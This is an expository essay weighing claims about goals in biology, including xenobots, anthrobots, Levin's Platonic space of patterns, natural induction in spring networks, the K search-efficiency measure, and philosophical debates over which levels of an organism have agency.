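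A similar test of clustering could use two different rules adjusted to work at the same speed and with the same timing. Cells should still cluster if they gather because similar neighbours are more predictable, but clustering should fall to the level of the controls if speed and timing are the cause. The experimenter could also reassign the cells' rules at random when clustering reaches its peak. If clustering is a goal of the system, it should return to that peak as long as enough swaps remain. If speed is the cause, the recovery should be weaker because much of the sorting is already over.

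Levin told Solms that his laboratory was testing how many interactions cells need before they cluster. As of late November 2026, no later title in the Levin Lab's *Preprints* mentions sorting.

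## Organisation with no history of selection

Biologists normally credit natural selection with giving living things their set points and feedback loops. Levin thinks selection can't be the whole source of biological goals, because some clusters of cells organise themselves in ways that never helped any ancestor. His main examples are xenobots (swimming balls of frog cells) and anthrobots (swimming balls of human airway cells). In his talk *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence*, he points out that there has never been selection "to be a good xenobot" and asks where a xenobot's goals come from.

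The question assumes that xenobots have goals and that selection on frogs doesn't already explain them.

### Balls of frog cells

Some xenobots have a history of selection, but only in a computer. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* reports that the bodies of the first xenobots came from a simulated evolutionary search that favoured designs for movement. Levin's argument depends on a simpler kind of xenobot that takes shape without a design.

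Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) explain how to make a swimming organism from frog cells in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*. A biologist removes cells from the top of an early frog embryo, where most would have become skin, and leaves them in mild salt water without editing their genes. They stick together in a ball of about 3,000 cells. After three days the ball starts to grow cilia, tiny beating hairs that drive it through the water, usually along a corkscrew path. It lives for 10 to 14 days, until the food stored in the egg runs out.

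The balls can also repair themselves. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes an experiment in which researchers cut xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. The wounds closed within 15 minutes, the xenobots became round again, and none died. Being round is therefore a goal of a xenobot in the minimal sense.

The best-known result is that xenobots can make more xenobots. Kriegman's team put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of these cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells stuck together and grew into swimming balls over five days. The researchers then moved these balls to a fresh dish with more loose cells. Without xenobots in the dish, the loose cells produced no offspring. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the last, so the copying stopped after one generation in four of five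 trials and after two in the fifth.

The team then used a simulation to search for parent shapes that would keep the process going longer. The best one they could build was a C, which scoops up loose cells in its opening. Real C-shaped xenobots averaged three generations, compared with 1.2 for round ones, although there were only three trials and a fungus cut one short. Their offspring were round, because surface tension pulls a cluster of cells into a ball. Since they didn't inherit the shape that made their parents better at reproducing, natural selection could not have built on it.

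Xenobots push inert particles together just as they do cells, so the copying looks like a side effect of swimming among sticky cells. Douglas Blackiston, who built them, calls it "a fragile process" that depends on the experimenter's careful adjustments.

### Balls of human cells

Anthrobots show that the effect isn't limited to frogs or embryos. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, started with single cells from adult human airways. Over two weeks in a gel, each cell multiplied into a hollow ball with cilia on the inside. The team then dissolved the gel and moved the balls into liquid, in dishes they couldn't stick to. Within a week, the cilia were on the outside and many of the balls could swim.

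Anthrobots are between 30 and 500 micrometres wide, swim at 5 to 50 micrometres a second and live for 45 to 60 days. Of 2,281 balls, about half never moved in three weeks, though most of those had cilia. The team filmed some 200 swimmers for five hours and sorted their paths into circles, straight lines, curves and mixtures of these. A drug that blocks cilia sharply reduced movement.

The team also placed anthrobots on a sheet of cultured human nerve cells with a scratch through it. In Levin's description, about a dozen formed a cluster that bridged the gap, and nerve tissue grew across the gap beneath them over the next four days. Pieces of inert gel did not have this effect, according to Scientific American's *Robots Made from Human Cells Can Move on Their Own*. Gumuskaya told the magazine that the team didn't know the mechanism, and Levin suspected that the anthrobots send chemical signals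 to the nerve cells.

*The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025) also reports that anthrobots can heal themselves, and that the cells' epigenetic age, an estimate of age from chemical marks on DNA, drops markedly when they form an anthrobot. Levin says more than 9,000 genes change their activity.

### Old parts in a new place

The obvious reply to Levin is that xenobots and anthrobots reuse parts that selection shaped in ordinary bodies. Cilia spread mucus over a frog's skin and sweep it out of human airways. Cells have to stick together to form any tissue, and they have to close wounds.

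Several of the xenobots' makers accept much of this reply. In *Biological Robots* (2023), four of them give separate views of the work. Blackiston writes that the cilia behave "like windup toys" and that biologists have known for decades that such tissue moves. Sam Kriegman says that young tadpoles glide the same way and at the same speed. He knows of no mechanism by which a xenobot's senses could guide its swimming, and he finds its healing consistent with a model in which particles blindly stick together.

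Jamie Davies, a developmental biologist at the University of Edinburgh, is also unimpressed by anthrobots. He told Scientific American that a free ball with beating cilia is bound to move and that this is "just Newtonian mechanics". Half of the anthrobots never swam, which supports his view, because so many failures would be surprising if the cells were working towards a body that swims. Balls with cilia on one side travel, while balls with cilia all over tend to stay put, presumably because the cilia push in different directions and the forces cancel out.

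Levin answers that the reply makes evolutionary explanation too easy. He argues that evolution is supposed to explain a creature's particular features by particular events in its past, and that nothing in the history of frogs points to xenobots. He also asks when the "computation" that produced xenobots took place, since the computation for frogs took place over millions of years of selection.

This view requires selection to explain more than biologists expect it to. A detached bicycle wheel released at the top of a hill rolls down in a curve and falls over. The designer never planned that curve, and nobody needed to compute it. The design explains why the wheel is round, and mechanics explains how a round object moves on a hill. Similarly, selection can explain why a frog's skin has cilia that beat together, and mechanics can explain what they do on a free ball of cells. Levin accepted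 something close to this in *Biological Robots*, where he calls the xenobots' abilities "explainable, after their discovery" by evolved features and physical laws.

His remaining complaint is that nobody could have predicted them. That is fair for the first swimming ball, though the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka thinks most developmental biologists would be less surprised by it than annoyed that they hadn't looked, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cells Form Into ‘Xenobots’ on Their Own*. The complaint is less fair for the C-shaped xenobots, because the team used a physical simulation to predict their advantage before building them.

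The reply covers swimming, sticking together, healing and the gathering of loose cells, but not yet the scratched nerve tissue. Cells in a body signal to one another all the time, so reuse is a plausible explanation there too, but it remains unconfirmed until someone identifies the signal.

Changes in gene activity are a harder case. Christoph Adami, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, told Quanta that someone should track them to find out whether xenobots really follow a new path of development. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) did so in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*. They compared xenobots with whole embryos of the same age, setting aside genes typical of skin because these would obviously be more active in a ball of skin. At least 537 gene transcripts were still more abundant in the xenobots, including some from genes that help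 animals sense sound and touch.

The team therefore vibrated the dish at 300 Hz. Seven xenobots stopped circling, swam faster and straighter, and went back to circling when the vibration ended. Five embryos showed no significant change. But the comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had given only the embryos tricaine, a drug that stops muscle movement by blocking responses to the senses. The drug could have hidden a response to the vibration.

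Even if the difference is real, the cells are using genes that frogs already have, and the more active ones tend to be ancient genes that frogs share with many other animals. Selection has had a very long time to act on these genes, but that doesn't explain why this particular set becomes active in a loose ball of skin. Pai and colleagues suggest that stressed cells try out patterns of gene activity until one relieves the stress. Gene activity did vary more between batches of xenobots than between batches of embryos, as that idea predicts, but there were only three batches of each.

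### Gene networks that learn

Levin also points to models of gene networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. He says some of these networks can learn in up to six ways "simply by virtue of their structure", without having evolved to do so.

One of the six is the kind of learning Pavlov found in dogs, which came to salivate at a signal that had regularly preceded food. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013) had already modelled it in gene networks. In a cell, a stress such as heat, which changes the activity of many genes, could take the place of food, and a chemical that normally has little effect could take the place of the signal.

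In a made-up example network, heat always switches on a response gene. A second gene, M, switches on only when heat and a chemical arrive together, and then keeps itself on. The chemical can also switch on the response gene, but only if M is on.

1. Before training, the chemical arrives alone. M is off, so nothing happens.
2. Heat and the chemical arrive together. The heat triggers the response, and M switches on.
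3. Later, the chemical arrives alone again. M is still on, so the response follows.

The network now responds to the chemical as if heat were coming, although no connection has changed. Its memory is one gene that stayed on. A network could have this wiring by chance or for some unrelated reason, so Levin is right that the ability to learn needn't have evolved for learning. But anyone who knows the wiring can predict the result, and a model that learns is not evidence that living cells learn.

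Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin reported in 2025 that training such models also raises their "causal emergence". *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* describes a system as having causal emergence if causes have stronger effects when we group its detailed states into a few broad ones. A common way to measure this is to start the system in each state equally often and calculate how much we can learn about its starting state from its next state.

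Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it jumps at random to any of those three, and from state 4 it stays in state 4. If it starts in each state equally often, the next state gives 0.81 bits of information about the starting state. Now call states 1 to 3 "low" and state 4 "high". Low always leads to low and high to high, so if the system starts in low and high equally often, the next state gives 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than with the four-state description.

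That gain comes entirely from starting the system in "low" half the time instead of three-quarters of the time. With the original proportions, the broad description would also score 0.81. But the effect doesn't always depend on this choice. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) found causal emergence with every measure it tested and with different ways of choosing the starting states. The effect was greatest when the detailed level was noisy, since grouping states can average out the noise.

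Pigozzi and colleagues used another version, which measures how much information the whole network carries about its future that its parts don't carry separately. For example, if a gene switches on only when exactly one of two others is on, knowing the state of only one of those two doesn't help predict whether the first gene will switch on, but knowing both is enough.

A high score on either version doesn't show that something has been added to the parts, because the detailed rules determine the broad ones. It also doesn't show that a system has a goal. If someone moves the four-state system from low to high, it stays there and doesn't correct the change. The finding is evidence that training makes these networks more integrated, but it doesn't explain where goals come from.

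### Springs that improve with shaking

A better challenge to selection's monopoly comes from a simulation of weights and springs. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Richard Watson and Levin, describe it in *Natural Induction*. They wanted a process that produces adaptive organisation without design, reproduction or competition between variants. It works like this:

1. Many weights lie on a flat surface, with springs joining pairs of them. Each spring has a natural length, but the springs pull against one another and can't all reach it. The weights settle into a compromise that leaves some tension.
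2. While the weights rest, the springs slowly give way. A spring with a natural length of 10 that spends a while stretched to 12 might end up with a natural length of 10.2.
3. A shock scatters the weights. They settle again, often into a different compromise, and the springs give way a little towards that one.
4. After many shocks, the springs carry traces of many compromises, and these traces affect where the weights settle next.

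The stored energy, which measures the tension, is

V = Σ ½k(r − l)²

where r is a spring's present length, l its natural length and k its stiffness, and the sum runs over all the springs. The weights move in whatever direction lowers V. The natural lengths also change so as to lower V, but much more slowly:

dl/dt = c(r − l)

where c is a small constant. Nothing in either rule refers to the network as a whole.

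Springs that give way will naturally end up less tense, so the team tested the arrangements in a copy of the network with its original springs. In eight of ten simulations with 300 weights, the final arrangement had an energy more than three standard deviations below the original network's average. If the energies follow a bell curve, the original network would reach an energy that low less than once in 700 tries.

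The improvement has two causes. First, the weights tend to reach low-tension arrangements from more starting positions, so they settle there more often and the springs adjust more to those arrangements. Second, the springs' adjustments reflect which distances go well together, so they can lead the weights to a new arrangement that combines good parts of earlier ones. Similarly, a host who has tried a dozen mediocre seating plans may have learned enough about which guests get on to find a better one.

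The same process can solve a problem set from outside. The team took a network of strong springs that don't give way and added weak springs that do. The weak springs steered the weights towards unusually good arrangements for the strong ones, and then stopped exerting any force.

By the end, a network returns to one of a few low-tension arrangements after each shock. This is a goal in the minimal sense, and it arose without selection. The marble in the bowl has this kind of goal too, but unlike the network, it never gets better at finding low places.

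The result supports the sufficiency claim, since weights and springs have no such goal by themselves. It also counts against Monod's view that selection is the only theory of adaptation compatible with objectivity. It doesn't establish how much the process matters in nature. The shocks have to be frequent enough to move the network through many arrangements but rare enough to let it settle, and the process works only on problems with the right kind of structure. Buckley and colleagues suggest looking for it in ecosystems and the chemistry that preceded life, but they don't claim that the conditions are common. Low tension also isn't good for a network in the way that food is good for a bacterium. To explain an organ this way, a biologist would have to show that reducing some kind of tension also helped the animal to live.

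*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026), which Levin co-wrote, already presents natural induction as a complement to selection. That is premature while the main evidence is a simulation, and no one has shown that natural induction explains xenobots. But it does show that organisation with no history of selection could have arisen by another physical process.

### Levin's space of patterns

Levin nevertheless goes much further in *Ingressing Minds* (2025), arguing that abilities without a history of selection suggest "an additional input" into bodies and minds. He proposes that these abilities come from a non-physical space of patterns, which he calls Platonic after Plato's realm of ideal forms. In his account, the space contains mathematical truths and more active patterns that he calls kinds of minds. Cells, machines and brains act as interfaces through which these patterns enter the physical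 world. On this view, a xenobot swims and heals as it does because a new arrangement of cells gives access to a new pattern.

Levin's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. Some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and a standard explanation is that prime-numbered cycles keep them out of step with predators. If a predator peaked every four years, a 12-year cicada would meet that peak every time it emerged, but a 13-year cicada would meet it only once in 52 years. Levin says that anyone who asks why 13 works has to turn from biology to mathematics. Nothing in the physical world could change which numbers are prime, but if the primes were different, the cicadas would behave differently. He concludes that non-physical facts already influence living things.

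The example shows that we need arithmetic to explain cicadas, but not that arithmetic affects them. Predators eat the cicadas that emerge in the wrong years, and we use arithmetic to work out which years those are. Levin's "if" is also hard to make sense of, because nobody can describe a world in which 13 divides evenly by 4. Biologists can instead ask what would happen if the predators had a different cycle, and that question has a physical answer.

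Levin himself raises the objection that Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia put to Descartes in the seventeenth century, when she asked how a non-physical mind could move a physical body. He replies that mathematics has always constrained physical things without pushing them, and that minds might do the same. But if the patterns influence cells only as the truths of geometry do, every physical explanation that uses mathematics already includes them. If they do more, cells should sometimes depart from what their physics and chemistry predict. Levin cites no such case, and says the behaviour of xenobots and sorting lists is consistent with physics.

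He prefers his proposal to emergence partly because he thinks emergence discourages research. He argues that if new abilities are just surprising facts, scientists can only record each one and wait for the next, whereas they could map an ordered space. This criticism is too strong, because Buckley's team treated the springs as an ordinary physical system and still worked out when a network will and won't improve.

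The proposal has few supporters so far, and Levin says he isn't claiming that the colleagues he thanks in his talk endorse it. Blackiston, who made the xenobots, rejects one of its premises. In *Biological Robots*, he criticises press reports that the cells spontaneously produce new functions, writing that "the data do not support these speculations".

### What the space of patterns predicts

Levin says in *Free Lunches* that he didn't discuss the idea publicly before 2025 because he had no research programme for it. He now proposes to build many new kinds of construct, record what they do, and work out which features go with which patterns. These experiments are worthwhile, but a biologist who believed only in cells and physics would also have reason to do them. Levin doesn't know whether the space is crowded or nearly empty, or what gives it its structure. He suspects that the patterns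 change and interact, but says he has no evidence yet. So no one can yet use the proposal to predict what the next construct will do.

He asks whether a construct might provide "free compute", meaning results that its physical parts did not do the work to produce. The answer could distinguish his view from the physical accounts in this section, which would all be wrong if a cluster of cells reliably solved a problem in fewer physical steps than any possible method requires. Nobody has reported anything like this. The learning networks and the springs get their results from steps that anyone can follow.

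A more practical test would build on Levin's suggestion in *Biological Robots* that readers register predictions about what such cells will do. One group could predict the behaviour of a new construct from a map of patterns in earlier ones, and another from a simulation of its cells, cilia and surface tension. If the map consistently gave better predictions, the simulation would be missing something, though the missing factor could still be physical. Simulation has already had one success, with the C-shaped xenobot.

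## Which levels of an organism have goals

When someone cuts a xenobot and it becomes round again, the goal of being round seems to belong to the whole xenobot. But each of its cells also keeps its own acidity steady, and feedback between molecules holds other quantities steady inside each cell. Biologists and philosophers mostly agree about what cells and tissues do, but they disagree about how many of these levels have goals of their own because they disagree about what something has to do to count as having a goal.

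### Goals at every scale

Levin and Dennett gave the most generous answer in their 2020 essay, *Cognition all the way down*. For them, an agent is anything with a structure that lets it use information to carry out tasks, starting with preserving itself, and it need not be conscious or understand anything. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball quotes their aim as "to naturalise cognition", not "to anthropomorphise morphogenesis". They wanted to explain thinking as an elaborate form of something cells already do.

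*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) describes a body as nested layers, from molecular pathways up to the whole animal, each able to reach some goals in its own "problem space". A problem space consists of the states a system can be in and the moves between them. A cell moves through possible patterns of gene activity, a tissue through possible shapes, and an animal through its surroundings.

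Levin compares such systems by the size of the largest goal that each can pursue, which he calls its "cognitive light cone". (In physics, a light cone marks off the events that a signal from one place and time can reach.) A goal here is an end state that the system can reliably reach despite obstacles and damage to its own parts. *E. coli* deals with the chemicals around one cell over seconds or minutes. The cells that rebuild an axolotl's leg produce a structure centimetres long over several months, so together they have a much larger light cone than any of them has alone.

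A simple system can have a large goal, though. A thermostat in an aircraft hangar controls the temperature across a hundred metres. Levin's definition requires a system to cope with damage to its own parts, which this thermostat can't do, but an engineer could fix that by adding a spare sensor and heater.

On the multi-scale view, a whole also changes its parts' surroundings so that the easiest thing for each part to do serves the whole. The part does whatever is easiest and needs no information about the larger goal.

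Wholes affect their parts. In a nerve cell, channels in the membrane let charged particles through, which changes the voltage across the membrane, and the voltage determines which channels open. The voltage is a property of the whole cell, not of any one channel. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, use this example to argue against talk of agents. They see it as feedback between two scales and think that calling the voltage an agent would add nothing.

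A tissue that reaches its usual end state while its cells behave unusually would be better evidence for the multi-scale view. In 1945 the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser described salamander larvae with extra sets of chromosomes and unusually large cells. The larvae's organs had fewer cells but kept a normal structure. Chis-Ciure and Levin mention that a single extremely large cell can bend to form a structure that many cells normally build together.

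In a hypothetical tube, eight cells, each 10 micrometres wide, normally form a ring 80 micrometres around. If the cells doubled in width and still formed rings of eight, each ring would be 160 micrometres around. If four cells instead form a ring of 80 micrometres, the tissue has kept its size by changing what its cells do. That size is a goal of the tissue in the minimal sense, even if the cells achieve it simply by responding to how stretched they are.

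Goals at different levels can also conflict. In a human embryo, the cells between the future fingers die, which separates the fingers. Those cells fail to preserve themselves, but the hand reaches its normal shape.

### Measuring a search against chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin would rather measure intelligence than argue about the word. They define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

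where τ_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by random moves and τ_agent is the average cost for the real system. The cost can be time or energy. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra point means a search ten times as efficient.

Their simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to a target 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. An amoeba crawling at random would take roughly L²/D to reach the target, where L is the distance and D measures how quickly random crawling spreads cells out. D is 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that an amoeba following the signal takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient and K is a little over 2.

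The estimate of 100 seconds looks too short. The same paper reports that the amoeba pushes out a bulge of about 3 micrometres about every 15 seconds. Even if the cell moved forward by the full length of each bulge, the trip would take 500 seconds, and K would be about 1.5.

The choice of baseline matters far more. A grain of sand a tenth of a millimetre wide sinks through 10 centimetres of water in about 12 seconds. If only jostling by water molecules moved it, the same journey would take about 70,000 years by the same formula. The grain therefore has a K of about 11, far above the amoeba's.

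Chis-Ciure and Levin could fairly object that gravity belongs to the rules of the problem space, which the random searcher and the real system must share. With gravity in the rules, the grain scores 0. But the amoeba's response to the chemical is physics too. Anyone who leaves that response out of the rules has already decided that it belongs to an agent and that the grain's fall does not. K therefore can't show that a system has a goal, though it can measure how well the system reaches one.

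The baseline also accounts for most of their more striking result, a K of 21 for flatworms that regrow heads able to tolerate barium. They assume that the worm must find the right ten genes to change out of about 2,700 that respond to barium, which allows 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 2 × 10²⁰ years, whereas the worms took 37 days.

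They call this baseline very conservative. It is conservative about the number of genes, but it also assumes that only one combination works and that getting nine genes right is no better than getting none right. If each correct change helped a little and the cells kept it, the cells could find all ten by testing at most 27,000 single changes. The stem cells could do that in one 30-hour round, which would make the worm's K about −1.5. Probably neither assumption is quite right, but the choice between them changes the score by more than 22 points.

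Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is "only as good as the null model" and see an advantage in making researchers state their assumptions. Even with a good null model, K wouldn't show which level has the goal. The flatworm calculation assigns the score to the whole worm, although its stem cells do the searching.

### Moving a part to another place

Bourrat and Barron propose a stricter test. They imagine moving an entity elsewhere in its normal biological environment. If it can still maintain itself and reproduce, it is a candidate for having goals. If it survives only in a particular position within a larger system, any goals belong to the larger system. They speak of candidates because they don't try to settle what it takes to really have a goal, and they consider only survival and reproduction.

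| Entity | What happens after the move | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The cell generally can't copy it without a starting point for copying, and may destroy it as foreign DNA | No |
| Autonomous retrotransposon (DNA that codes for its own copying enzymes) | It can insert new copies of itself into the cell's DNA | Yes |
| Human cell | Many types survive and some divide, but a long motor neuron soon dies | Often |
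| Skin | It dies unless it connects to a blood supply | No |
| Animal, plant or fungus | It usually survives and reproduces | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | It usually thrives, and beekeepers move hives routinely | Yes |

Tissues fail because they need the right connections. Bourrat and Barron allow for exceptions, such as very small grafts and the tissue of flatworms, which have no blood vessels to reconnect. They also consider organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells. These can live outside a body, but they would die if placed at random in the laboratory.

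When an axolotl regrows a leg, Bourrat and Barron would assign the goal to the animal. On the multi-scale view, the tissue also has the goal, because it returns to a particular form after damage. Bourrat and Barron regard this as a "metonymic fallacy", the mistake of crediting a part with something that belongs only to the whole.

But something can correct errors without being independent. Skin closes a cut through signals between nearby cells even though it needs blood, just as a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C even though it needs electricity. A newborn kangaroo crawls to its mother's pouch, attaches itself to a teat and stays there for weeks. It would die anywhere else in its normal environment, so on a strict reading of the test it is no better a candidate than a piece of skin. Yet reaching the teat is clearly a goal in the minimal sense.

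The test can also be too easy to pass. A burning twig dropped in dry grass keeps burning and starts more fires, although fire has no set point. Bourrat and Barron avoid this case by limiting the test to biology, but a retrotransposon is biological and passes because it copies itself. Like the self-copying programs in a computer's memory, it can do that without correcting any errors.

The result also depends on the choice of environment, as Bourrat and Barron acknowledge. A chromosome passes the test if the environment is the nucleus but fails if the environment is the whole cell. The test is most useful for working out what a part's activity contributes to, and less useful for finding out which parts correct errors. For example, a heart's beating keeps the animal alive, but it would serve no purpose outside the animal.

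### Where goals could begin

Other philosophers try to identify what kind of organisation a system needs to have goals. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio base their account on "closure of constraints". A constraint steers a process without being used up by it. For example, an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction, and a blood vessel constrains the flow of blood. Constraints still wear out, so something has to repair or replace them. A set of constraints has closure if its members repair or replace one another.

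A much simplified cell could have closure with three constraints. Enzymes make new membrane, ribosomes (which build proteins) make the enzymes, and the membrane holds the ribosomes and their ingredients together. If any of the three fails, the other two eventually fail too. On this account, the goal of each part is its contribution to keeping the loop going. A thermostat lacks closure because its parts don't make or repair one another.

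Closure classifies the newborn kangaroo better than the relocation test does, because the kangaroo makes and repairs its own parts even though it needs milk. A single skin cell also makes and repairs its own parts, though it needs blood. Skin as a tissue is harder to classify, because its cells replace one another but also depend on a loop that includes the heart and lungs. Whether it counts as closed depends on how much outside help a closed loop may have.

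By Fulda's standards, closure does well at locating agency among physical causes, because a biologist can trace which part maintains which. But the same tracing explains the loop without mentioning goals, so closure does less to show that explanations need them. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think accounts in this tradition risk treating agency as a basic property of life unless they explain how it could arise gradually from simpler matter. They also reserve "agency" for systems that adjust how they interact with their environment in anticipation of what may happen. Virenque and Mossio (2023), in *What is Agency?*, approach agency from the theory of autonomy and discuss how agency relates to evolution and cognition.

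Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at Berkeley, looked for something simpler than a cell. Since 2006 he has developed a thought experiment called the autogen, which García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, compare to a virus that needs no host. It links two chemical processes:

- **Reciprocal catalysis:** two catalysts help to make each other. Catalyst F turns one raw material into catalyst C, and C turns another raw material into F. Without anything to contain them, the catalysts use up the raw materials nearby and drift apart.
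- **Self-assembly:** the second reaction also releases a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell. Without a fresh supply of these molecules, the shell stops growing.

The by-product is most plentiful where the catalysts are most active, so shells tend to enclose some of each catalyst. The reactions then stop, and the catalysts can't drift apart. If the shell breaks near raw materials, the catalysts start working again and produce more of the by-product, which forms a new shell. They may also produce enough for a second autogen.

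A closed shell with both catalysts inside is a goal of this system in the minimal sense. García-Valdecasas and Deacon make a stronger claim, based on the difference between a terminal state, where change stops by itself, and a target state, which a system has to do work to reach or maintain. The bottom of the bowl is a terminal state for the marble. They claim the closed autogen is a target state because the shell stops the reactions before they would have stopped by themselves.

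This distinction is less sharp than they suggest, since every reaction in the autogen also runs in its chemically favoured direction. The autogen differs more clearly from the marble in how its repair begins. Damage releases the catalysts, which then make the material that repairs it. A chipped crystal can also regrow in a concentrated enough solution, but it uses material that is already there.

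If chemists built an autogen, it would support the sufficiency claim and place the first goals below the level of the cell. It would also separate goals from copying, since García-Valdecasas and Deacon don't think copying alone gives a molecule a goal. They also think an autogen has a minimal representation of its own form, but a goal doesn't seem to require one, because *E. coli* holds a set point without representing it.

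### Direction from a surrounding field

All these accounts locate goals inside the system. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that direction always comes from a larger surrounding "field", a physical structure such as the food gradient around a bacterium. The bacterium heads for the food from many starting positions, and returns to its course after hitting a grain of sand, because the gradient is present in all those places. The cell has the machinery to detect the gradient and swim, but nothing inside it contains information about where the food is.

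Fields can also lie inside an organism. Thyroid hormone circulates through the body and directs the heart, liver and muscles, which all have receptors for it. A body is therefore a hierarchy in which larger structures guide smaller ones. This resembles Levin's claim that wholes change the options open to their parts, and Babcock and McShea take their idea of a field partly from him. The idea also fits embryos, where the gradient of BMP activity from back to belly guides cells that have no other sign of their position.

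However, a field can't supply the whole goal. If a mutation reversed a bacterium's response, so that it tumbled more as food increased, the same gradient would lead it away from the food. The gradient provides information about direction, but the cell's circuit determines whether the cell moves up or down the gradient.

The set point of *E. coli* is even harder to locate in a field, because the cell returns to it even in a uniform solution. Babcock and McShea could say that conditions throughout the cell form a field for its enzymes. But they already count an advertising campaign as a field, and if every larger thing that influences a smaller one counts as a field, the theory no longer helps identify which systems have goals.

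### Whether agency has a research programme

DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept that people traditionally use for human behaviour. In their paper, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that applying it to the rest of biology has produced nothing researchers can test. They mainly criticise a 2022 paper by the biologist Sonia Sultan and colleagues, who call agency "an empirical property" of living things and say it needs a kind of explanation that mechanisms don't provide.

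One of Sultan's reasons is that the same parts behave differently in different surroundings. She thinks a description of the parts can't explain this, so biologists have to start from the whole system and work down. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that biologists can include the surroundings in the mechanism. For example, a stem cell becomes different types of cell in different tissues, and researchers explain this by adding the signals it receives from its neighbours. Their answer seems right, although Sultan's argument is still a useful warning against studying parts in isolation.

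Sultan and colleagues define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or keeps "by making adaptive responses across a range of conditions". DiFrisco and Gawne object that "adaptive" is ambiguous. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. Males kept away from females live longer. The behaviour harms the individual, and researchers can find out whether it is adaptive only by checking whether males that behave this way leave more offspring. But if "adaptive" means favoured by natural selection, then "agency" seems to mean the same thing as "adaptation".

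They also point out that animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, yet nobody calls death their goal. This is also a problem for the minimal definition, which already counts the marble as having a goal. Feedback control distinguishes death from a goal such as keeping blood sugar steady. If a doctor postpones a patient's death by treating pneumonia, nothing in the patient's body speeds up another illness to make up for the delay, but if the patient's blood sugar falls, glucagon raises it again.

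Another of their objections counts against Sultan more than against Levin. They argue that no experiment can show that a whole organism caused something, because an experimenter can change the whole only by changing its parts or properties. Levin's experiments do change particular properties, such as the voltage pattern in a flatworm. He is more vulnerable to their criticism of the idea that goals diminish gradually as systems get simpler. They reply that the wingless ancestors of birds could not fly "to a lesser degree", and that saying they could would not help explain how flight evolved.

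Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error. He admits that some writers present agency as a rival to mechanism and natural selection, but he regards it as a product of both. Selection gave animals eyes, but explaining vision still requires optics and neuroscience. Similarly, he says, "evolution introduces goals", and biologists still have to find out how animals pursue them. In an earlier review for the Templeton Foundation (2023), Ball rejected the argument that goals must be illusory because molecules have none. Atoms have no emotions either, he wrote, and we don't conclude that emotions are unreal.

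Ball is right that a high-level description can pick out something real. But DiFrisco and Gawne rely on two kinds of explanation, selection and the mechanisms behind a behaviour, and they doubt that biologists need a third. Ball compares agency to melting, which physicists still talk about even though they can describe what each water molecule does. The concept of melting is useful to physicists because they can measure a melting point and predict how pressure will shift it. For agency, Ball says only that a practical measure seems "at least conceivable". K is an attempt at such a measure, but it can't yet distinguish an agent from a sinking grain of sand.

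### Experiments that began with a goal

DiFrisco and Gawne challenge supporters of agency to show what the idea can do for research that existing methods can't do better. Levin's best answer is probably the decision to cut the normal-looking flatworms again, though another team found a similar hidden change by looking for mechanisms. Fankhauser's large-celled salamanders support the idea that tissues have goals, but they came from research on chromosomes rather than from that idea.

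Genes fail Bourrat and Barron's test, but some of the most productive talk of goals is about them. Biologists often reason as if a gene were trying to spread copies of itself. In many ants and bees, the unusual way that sex is inherited makes a worker more closely related to her sisters than to her brothers, by three-quarters to one-quarter if the queen has mated once. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. So genes acting in workers should spread best if the colony invests three times as much in raising females as males, while genes acting in the queen should spread best with equal investment.

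Robert Trivers and Hope Hare tested this in 1976 and reported ratios close to three to one in several ant species, although other biologists disputed their analysis. A population geneticist can derive the same ratios by counting gene copies, without any mention of trying, but asking what each side would "want" makes the possible conflict easy to notice. DiFrisco and Gawne accept such language when it is openly metaphorical, so this example doesn't answer their challenge. It does show that describing an entity in terms of goals can guide research even when the entity has none.

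Ball's example of error correction is closer to an answer, because a molecule can be an error only if there is something it should have been. Suppose the right building block for a protein binds 100 times as well as a wrong one. A single check would then let through about one error in 100. If a cell makes only one error in 10,000, it must be doing something more. A second independent check would be enough, since 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. The physicist John Hopfield proposed a mechanism of this kind, called kinetic proofreading, in 1974. This reasoning works back from the cell's accuracy to a mechanism, but someone who had never thought of accuracy as a goal could have noticed the same mismatch between two measured rates.

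None of these cases required a kind of agency that mechanisms can't explain, but they count against DiFrisco and Gawne's stronger claim that talk of goals has brought no progress. DiFrisco and Gawne acknowledge that such talk can be useful when nobody knows how a system works, which is when researchers most need help choosing an experiment.

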